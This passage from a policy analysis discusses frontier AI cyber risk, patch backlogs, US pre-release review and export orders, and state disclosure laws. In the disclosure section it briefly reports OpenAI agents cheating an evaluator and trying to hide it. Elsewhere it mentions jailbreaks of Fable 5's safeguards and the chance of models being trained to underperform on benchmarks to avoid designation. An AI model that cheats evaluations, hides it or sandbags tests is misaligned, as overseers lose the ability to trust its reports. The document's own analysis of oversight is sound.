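| Someone publishes the weights | Attackers have it | Install critical fixes within days and watch logs more closely |
| A restricted model leaks | Attackers may have it already | Go straight to the response for published weights |

The triggers have to be specific, because the lead on general benchmarks has changed about every seven weeks since early 2024, and a team that went on alert each time would soon stop taking alerts seriously. Results on cyber tests are a better trigger. Notice can also be very short at the second stage. Z.ai gave two weeks' notice, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

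Using reserve staff to double a team's capacity can cut the time it takes to clear a backlog by far more than half. A team might normally receive 10 serious updates a week and be able to install 12. If it receives 36 a week for 13 weeks after a release, the same 3.6-fold rise that Epoch AI measured in May, it builds up a backlog of 312. When arrivals return to normal, the team can install only two more updates a week than it receives, so it needs three years to catch up. If reserves double its capacity to 24 from the release until the backlog clears, the backlog peaks at 156 and is gone about 11 weeks after arrivals return to normal. The reserves could be contractors, or engineers from other departments who have practised the work beforehand.

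Attackers will probably use only a few of those 312 flaws, or about four at the 1.3% rate. Nobody knows which ones, but past attacks offer some guidance. Of the 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck knew attackers had exploited in the first half of 2026, nearly a third were in content management systems, which run websites, and almost 14% were in devices at the edge of a network. Severity scores are less reliable. Brinqa found that the two flaws that mattered in September scored so low that a severity filter would bury them.

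Anthropic's advice to defenders is mostly old. The company recommends testing and installing patches faster, tightening default settings, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping detailed logs. The last three work even against flaws that nobody has found yet. A team that can't speed up its patching, such as one that runs hospital equipment, should put more of its effort into those three.

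Planners should also work from the earliest plausible date instead of the average. For cyber capability, this is currently four months after a closed model's release, though a leak could eliminate that delay. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests checking whether a plan is complete by sorting its measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects. Patches are a defence. If a capability arrives before the patches, an organisation has to rely on remedies, such as offline backups and staff who can work for a week without computers.

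### Biology has no quick patch

The adaptation buffer also applies to biological weapons, but giving defenders a model so they can fix weaknesses doesn't work well there. A model that finds a software flaw shows defenders what to repair, while one that helps someone make a known pathogen gives doctors little new information. Immunity also can't be distributed like a software update. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation, which was exceptionally fast but still longer than the present lag in cyber capability.

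Open-weight models seem to be close behind the frontier in biology too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI that placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. CAISI also found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. These tests measure what a model will explain, but a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so a working weapon may take an attacker much longer to obtain than a helpful model.

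Defenders can intervene at the physical steps. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks earlier, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not a biosecurity expert. All of them take longer to set up than a software patch takes to write, and a few months of early access to a model would barely help. But most of them work whichever pathogen an attacker chooses, so governments can build them before they know what the next model can do. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to being able to do this.

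## Government review before release

A government that wants to give defenders more time can intervene before a model reaches the public. It can use four powers, which place very different burdens on developers and users.

| Power | What the government does | Example from mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | Learns what a developer is about to release | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol for US officials |
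| Testing | Measures the model's capabilities or safeguards | US and British officials tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before launch |
| Choosing early recipients | Decides or influences who gets the model first | About 20 customers got GPT-5.6 Sol before everyone else |
| Blocking | Prevents or reverses a release | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a Commerce Department order |

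Under earlier agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government access to their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

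### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing an earlier version in May. The signed order allows 30 days for government review, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the release provisions. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models qualify.

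The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Each of these steps depends on the developer's consent.

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe them as a period before public release, but the public may wait much longer. Power companies and software maintainers who are to receive early access must also wait out the 30 days. Unless officials find and report flaws themselves during that time, the review delays the start of defensive work.

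Section 2 of the order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and prioritise repairs. Because checking and repair are the slowest stages, the clearinghouse may help defenders more than the review itself. However, the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse.

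The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems also creates a target for spies.

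Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause doesn't stop officials from requiring a licence under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after it launched Fable 5. The directive required the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

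The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, relayed reports that the order followed a report from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, and that the White House feared China could gain access to the model.

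Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so recalling models by this standard would halt nearly all new releases.

That argument is persuasive if Anthropic described the evidence correctly. A jailbreak affects public safety to the extent that it gives attackers something they couldn't get from another available model. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the order had a factual basis. But the government never published its case, and officials may have had information that Anthropic and Stamos lacked.

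The Commerce Department partly reversed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, it allowed approved partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department lifted the order on 30 June. For four days, approved organisations could use the version without cyber safeguards while the public could not use the safer one. This made some sense because officials could check a short list of infrastructure operators but not Fable's millions of users.

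### Doubts about the legal basis

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters to chipmakers about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the directive's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

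*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

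Both grounds depend on treating use of the model as an export. A customer in Toronto who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the supplier transfers no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that existing law does not. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

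Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but doubts whether that worry can justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in every country. The firm suggests that the department could instead publish a control with technical parameters, so that all developers would know which models raise concern. Such a rule would take longer to write than a private letter, but companies could read it before launching a product.

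If the department's interpretation is right, the department already has something close to a power to block releases, because few large developers could quickly exclude every foreign user. Lifting the order after 18 days did not settle whether the interpretation is right, so the question could arise again with the next model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and the government had asked it to start with a limited release. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported roughly 20 approved customers.

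Accounts differ on how much power officials had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). If Altman was right, officials could reject customers as well as see who was on the list.

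OpenAI was under no legal order, but it was deciding how to respond two weeks after the government had effectively taken a competitor's best product off the market. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the June executive order as "voluntary in form". That qualification is fair, because a developer that refuses a request has to consider what officials might do under export law.

Sol became generally available on 9 July, after a 13-day delay. Nine days later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described power over access as shifting from technology companies to the government. Officials had clearly gained influence over release timing, so premise 2, that firms largely decide, was weaker in June than in April. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to finish and offer their models, and the government delayed general access by less than three weeks in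 each case.

### Defenders who depend on one supplier

About 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's strongest cyber model when it became unavailable. Those the government approved regained access after 14 days. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so its partners in other countries probably waited the full 18 days.

A two-week break in searching for flaws may have done little damage to organisations that already had a backlog of them to repair. Losing the model was more serious for teams that used it to write patches or watch their networks for intruders, because those jobs can't wait. If they had been attacked during the break, they would also have had to respond with unfamiliar tools.

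The obvious precaution is to have a second supplier. On 12 June, the best alternative was probably GPT-5.5, which was a few months behind Mythos Preview in cyber capability. A team could have kept working by switching to GPT-5.5 if it had already tested the model, signed a contract and adapted its software.

Two American suppliers give less protection than two independent ones would, because one government can restrict both at once. If each had an independent 5% chance of being unavailable in a given month, both would be unavailable in only 0.25% of months. But on 26 June, most customers could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol and had to rely on the previous generation. A hospital or power company that needs guaranteed access should therefore also keep an open-weight model on its own machines. That model will be weaker, but it will keep working even if a government orders its developer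 to withdraw it.

### The framework nobody can read

The administration was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies two days after it lifted the export order, Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. The White House said on 3 August that it had met the 60-day deadline for the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

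Officials showed the resulting framework to companies the next day but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited firms and allied governments had to guess at its contents. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

Most of what is known comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.

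Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to release. This is sensible, given how far the early version of Mythos Preview had misled some testers. But a company has less time to fix a problem in a nearly finished model, and more money at stake if it has to postpone the launch.

By September the companies were partly working from memory because officials had not let them copy or photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported on 9 September that the companies still didn't know how to begin a review or who would carry it out. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry, "you know what I mean". The framework had no process for reporting incidents to the public, a gap the Hugging Face breach had made obvious. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed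 on 10 September that the White House had still not released the document.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. If they were public, developers could train models to do badly on them and avoid designation, and attackers could learn which systems the government considers vulnerable. But the government could tell developers whom to contact, how long a review lasts and how to contest a decision without revealing the tasks.

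The administration has since put more public effort into how companies supervise themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results. The White House had announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord leaves room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

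In December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted dates for these promises. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to hire its auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. Minimum standards for technical controls are due by the end of January, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by then. None of the dates applies to the government's own review of a model, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

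### Testing without a veto in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute has focused on testing. In 2026 it tested Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the developers decided whether to release them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 even though the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. An agency with a veto might have asked for more time. It would also have had to decide, with little evidence, whether partial progress by skilled testers justified keeping the model from everyone.

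The institute publishes much of its work, so security teams outside government can use it. For example, its estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones helps a bank or hospital plan, even without access to the models. Those teams can't use results from a classified American benchmark unless officials choose to share them. The institute also tests open-weight models, which the American framework leaves out, though sometimes only after their release.

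CAISI, a similar body in the United States, tested GLM-5.3, but the June order gave it no role of its own. When Axios' *AI+ Government* asked why, the Commerce Department declined to answer. The NSA knows far more than most agencies about offensive hacking, so it is a reasonable choice for a cyber benchmark. It is a less obvious choice for testing biological risks or publishing results that ordinary companies can use.

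### Mandatory testing on the aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a permanent law to replace improvised orders and requests. He compares AI models with aircraft, which need technical approval before they carry passengers. Under the law, a qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers.

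The government could then block or reverse a release if it found the risks unacceptable. Amodei would confine this power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The proposal also calls for model weights to meet security standards and for incidents to be reported promptly.

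Amodei says he did not want such a law earlier because the risks were still vague in 2023 and 2024, and a detailed law might have imposed useless requirements and missed the real dangers. He thinks Mythos Preview changed that by making the cyber risk concrete. His reasoning supports mandatory cyber tests more strongly than the other three kinds, which are harder to design well and have less direct evidence of danger behind them.

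With a compute threshold, a developer knows before training whether the law will apply. But a fixed limit goes out of date, because more efficient training would eventually let a developer match Mythos Preview while staying below it. The executive order's capability threshold fits the danger more closely, but nobody can be sure a model has crossed it without testing the model. A law could combine the two by using compute to decide which models must take a short test, and the test result to decide which need a full review.

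The comparison with aircraft has limits. An aircraft design may stay in service for decades, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with a new version after seven days. The regulator would need a rule for which updates require new tests, or developers would spend much of their time waiting for approval of minor changes. Attackers also keep looking for weaknesses after a model passes, so the power to reverse a release, which Amodei proposes, is useful, though the regulator couldn't recall open weights.

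### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes fixes to the existing executive order. Its main criticism is that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a technical mistake, no qualified outsider is in a position to notice.

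The federation would give the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These non-profits do technical work for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They already have secure buildings and relevant staff, which should limit the extra time and cost. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

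This would make technical errors easier to catch, but it would protect less well against political pressure. The centres may be independent of the companies, but they rely on the Defense Department for much of their work, and the department is in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

The proposal's other half is cheaper and easier to adopt. NIST, after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional water company could then check whether it qualified and prepare an application. At present it can't tell whether officials rejected it for a good reason or never considered it.

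OpenAI has not offered an equally detailed alternative, but in its June statement it asked for a repeatable process, which any system should provide. The company accepted the limited preview of Sol as a short-term step but objected to such control over access becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. One way to provide a repeatable process would be a review that expires automatically after 30 days unless the government gives written reasons for extending it. Officials could still stop a dangerous model, but they couldn't delay one indefinitely by failing to decide.

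### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. There is reason to suspect it in the June order and its framework because the review period shrank from 90 days to 30, three leading developers commented on the draft, and smaller firms have never seen the final text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Critics of the secrecy included both Londoño (2026) at the libertarian Cato Institute and the AI Now Institute, which is usually hostile to large technology companies.

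Mandatory testing could also protect the leading firms from competition. Anthropic can afford a team to manage government reviews, but such a team might take up much of a start-up's budget. The details of the rule deserve careful reading because Anthropic proposed it and plans to fund the campaign for it.

Supporters of review reply that a high threshold would exempt most small firms. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford a test, and a $5 million review would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model. Incumbents' advantage comes more from private knowledge of the rules than from the cost of testing, so publishing the procedure would remove much of it.

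### Delay to defenders

Any review that postpones a model's release also postpones its use in defence, and the order in which people get access greatly affects the delay. Suppose defenders need 59 days from first access to close most of the serious flaws a model finds, as in the software industry's usual timetable. If the government has the model to itself for the first 30 days, the public release has to wait until day 89. If defenders get access on the first day, alongside the government, the model can be released on day 59 and they still have the full 59 days to prepare.

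If partner access and government review started together, partners would receive a model before officials had finished checking it. To reduce that risk, access could begin with the most carefully vetted organisations and expand as results came in. The arrangement is practical, since Anthropic gave some partners Mythos Preview weeks before announcing it.

If only one developer waited this long, it would often lose its lead before it could sell the product. A legal requirement avoids this problem if it applies equally to all leading developers.

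### Political misuse

A government that can block a model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained in June that political appointees were deciding who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." Just Security noted speculation that officials had targeted Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military use of its models.

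The public evidence doesn't settle whether they did. OpenAI also had to restrict a model that month, which suggests a wider concern about cyber capability. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after its own. The government could have ended much of the speculation by explaining why it treated the two companies differently.

In reply, Amodei proposes writing the limits into the law. Anthropic argued for the same thing on the day of the order, when it supported a power to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder. The June letter had no public explanation or settled legal basis. The danger would remain without a law, since officials have already found a way to stop a model without one.

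### Models released abroad

American review doesn't bind foreign developers. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that companies joined the framework to stay on good terms with the government, but "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The exemption for open-weight models leaves more models unreviewed, because it also covers American developers. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open models, but reviewing a Chinese model before its release would still require the developer's cooperation.

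Domestic delays also use up part of the American lead. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber capability, so a one-month review that kept a model from most defenders would take away between a seventh and a quarter of the time they have before open-weight models catch up.

The objection is weaker for new capabilities than for existing ones. American developers have built every model at the general frontier since 2023, so reviewers in Washington would usually see a new danger before it appeared anywhere else. Moving abroad to avoid the review would be difficult because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. The review could give defenders an earlier start if officials pass on what they learn, though it would not stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing a similar model months later.

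## Disclosure duties and outside checks on developers

California, New York and the European Union leave release decisions about frontier models to the developer but require it to show how it made them. This burdens developers less than a government veto would. The disclosures could also help hospitals, banks and software maintainers prepare for new capabilities, but these groups mostly don't get the information before release.

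### Whom the laws cover

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and the heavier duties apply only to these companies.

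New York's RAISE Act, in the amended version published by the New York State Senate, uses the same thresholds for models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The EU AI Act is broader. It has no revenue threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level if it is comparably capable. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet the Act's requirements.

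| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or designation |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Risk report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | To the EU's AI Office, normally by release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
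| Internal use | Risk summary every three months | Risk summary every three months | Largely exempt until the model is on the market |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for the companies that matter most. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 3% of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

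### What developers must disclose

In California and New York, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework. But the company writes the framework and can loosen it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the change and its reasons, so it could change a rule, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

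The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, which the leading developers were already publishing, can serve as this report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by a Washington think tank, similarly found that the most ambitious bills in American states failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

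Both state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk leave out much of the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. They cover events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, the model need only give a person expert-level help, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight". An attack in which a criminal closely supervises a model while it builds an exploit therefore seems to fall outside the definitions, so a developer could comply without publishing anything about how much its model helps human hackers.

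The duty to report incidents has similar gaps. It covers theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. Developers that sign the EU code promise to report a theft of weights within five days.

The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to tell whether an event must be reported. Rosenbacke and colleagues relay a UN panel's finding that OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Both state laws cover models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It can also be unclear when the reporting period begins. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, and they might have started late because OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

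### Which duties give notice before a release

| Duty | Who gets the information | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | Everyone | Before release, but with no date or details of the next model |
| Notice of a very large model (EU) | European Commission | Usually before release |
| Summary of risks from internal use (California, New York) | A state office | Every three months, so possibly before release |
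| Transparency report (California, New York) | Everyone | Release day at the latest |
| Model report (EU code) | EU's AI Office | Normally by release |
| Change to a safety framework (California, New York) | Everyone | Up to 30 days after the change |
| Incident report (all three) | A state office or the AI Office | After the incident |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice should often arrive before training ends. Officials would learn from it that a big model was coming, but not whether the model was unusually good at hacking.

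Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced its restricted release. If quarterly filing dates are unrelated to when internal use starts, a 42-day period has about a 46% chance (42/91) of including one. Even then, few people would see the summary, because California's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. California's law lets officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to other agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. New York's office is allowed to share such summaries with other government bodies.

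Early access for partners also makes it unclear when a report is due. Under California law, such access isn't deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Some partners had Mythos Preview for weeks before the April announcement. If they were mainly testing the model, Anthropic owed no report yet, but if they were mainly searching their own software for flaws, the report was arguably due when they got access.

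New York could close much of this gap without a new law. An office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider extra reporting requirements. A rule requiring developers to announce when they start using a much stronger model internally would have given up to six weeks' notice of Mythos Preview.

### The laws' status in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) notes that Europe's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission could not fine the developers of these models until a year after that date.

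Illinois has gone further than the other two states. Its law, signed on 6 July, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement begins in 2028, but other parts of the law take effect in January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

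No federal statute overrides these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the main attempts to override them so far had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. The December 2025 order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

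Congress could still displace these state laws, and SB 53 itself gives way to federal law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a June draft, the Great American AI Act, closely followed the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state AI laws.

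The main bill now is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, presents this as limiting the override of state law to matters the bill itself regulates. In November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let states keep stricter rules. Under that minimum, if the federal deadline for incident reports were seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would stay in place but California's 15-day deadline would not. Other state rules would be harder to compare with the minimum, such as a requirement for faster reports of fewer kinds of incident.

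### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Disclosure laws mostly rely on what companies write about themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. The two companies have since announced terms.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
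| What they may see | Much of what an employee can | Material within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto but can redact narrowly | Their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| What they may stop | No power announced | No power announced |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's terms.

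Even narrow redactions can remove a lot. They did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, although METR was free to tell readers how much was missing.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison with bank supervision makes Anthropic look better than it should. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can eventually freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who can only inspect and publish is closer to an auditor, whose findings may come after the decision. Powers alone aren't enough, though. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but didn't use the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023.

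### Three questions for every developer

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, starts from a demanding definition of control. Somebody must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system while that still makes a difference, and answer for failing to do so. The paper asks every developer three questions:

1. Which people in the company have the authority to refuse, and who is accountable if it goes ahead?
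2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do once AI systems develop new models too quickly for people to review them?

A valid answer must include a named person, a date, a number outsiders can measure, and a stopping procedure that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything can say so. The paper's preferred measure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, because counting stops would reward a company for letting problems grow until it had to halt.

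For the first question, the paper proposes that the company write a decision record before it acts. The record shows who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could be undone. What happened is added later. The record covers the release and earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The public sees a summary, while the names of objectors stay with an outside supervisor so that junior staff can object safely. Reviewers should judge the decision on what people knew at the time. Otherwise managers may avoid risky decisions to protect their records, as surgeons can keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

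The supervisor would work inside the company, funded by a pool that all participating developers pay into. It could stop actions on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. A contract could create this power without a new law. New York's banks had a similar arrangement before the United States had a central bank: their clearing house examined members and expelled those that failed. But a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw from a contract, so lasting supervision will probably need legislation, according to the paper.

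For the third question, each company would publish a model's building time and checking time. Building time runs from the first training run to readiness for release. Checking time is how long outside reviewers with full access needed to complete a review whose scope was set beforehand. Checking can take longer than building. The danger is what the paper calls review debt, where a company trains or releases the next model before anyone has resolved serious doubts about the last one. The company would therefore also publish what it must finish before taking the next step. Companies would have an incentive to count building time from a later date or define the review narrowly, so the supervisor would eventually measure both times itself.

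For now, the paper recommends only that companies publish, since one developer can do that without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. Three of its authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea. The paper also acknowledges that the theories it draws on don't establish that the measures would work. A decision record still looks worth trying because it would be a small burden, but the case for a private supervisor with the power to order a stop is less certain.

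### GPT-6 Astra as a test

OpenAI published more about GPT-6 Astra than developers usually do, but its disclosures are still incomplete. Its framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee but does not show who approved this release. OpenAI did pause part of Astra's training for two weeks, but in response to an incident involving other models. The pause is therefore weak evidence that an employee who objected to Astra could have delayed its launch.

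The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research evaluated Astra's alignment, but neither could block its release. A government might have tried to, but lawyers still dispute the legal basis for doing so. Astra therefore had no outside supervisor by the paper's test.

OpenAI has said that extra safety work caused several weeks of delay, but that doesn't show how long the model took to build or how long a full independent review would have taken. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after the first customers got GPT-6 Astra. A full three-month review of GPT-6 Astra that started on its first release day would still have been under way when its successor came out.

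### Existing consumer law

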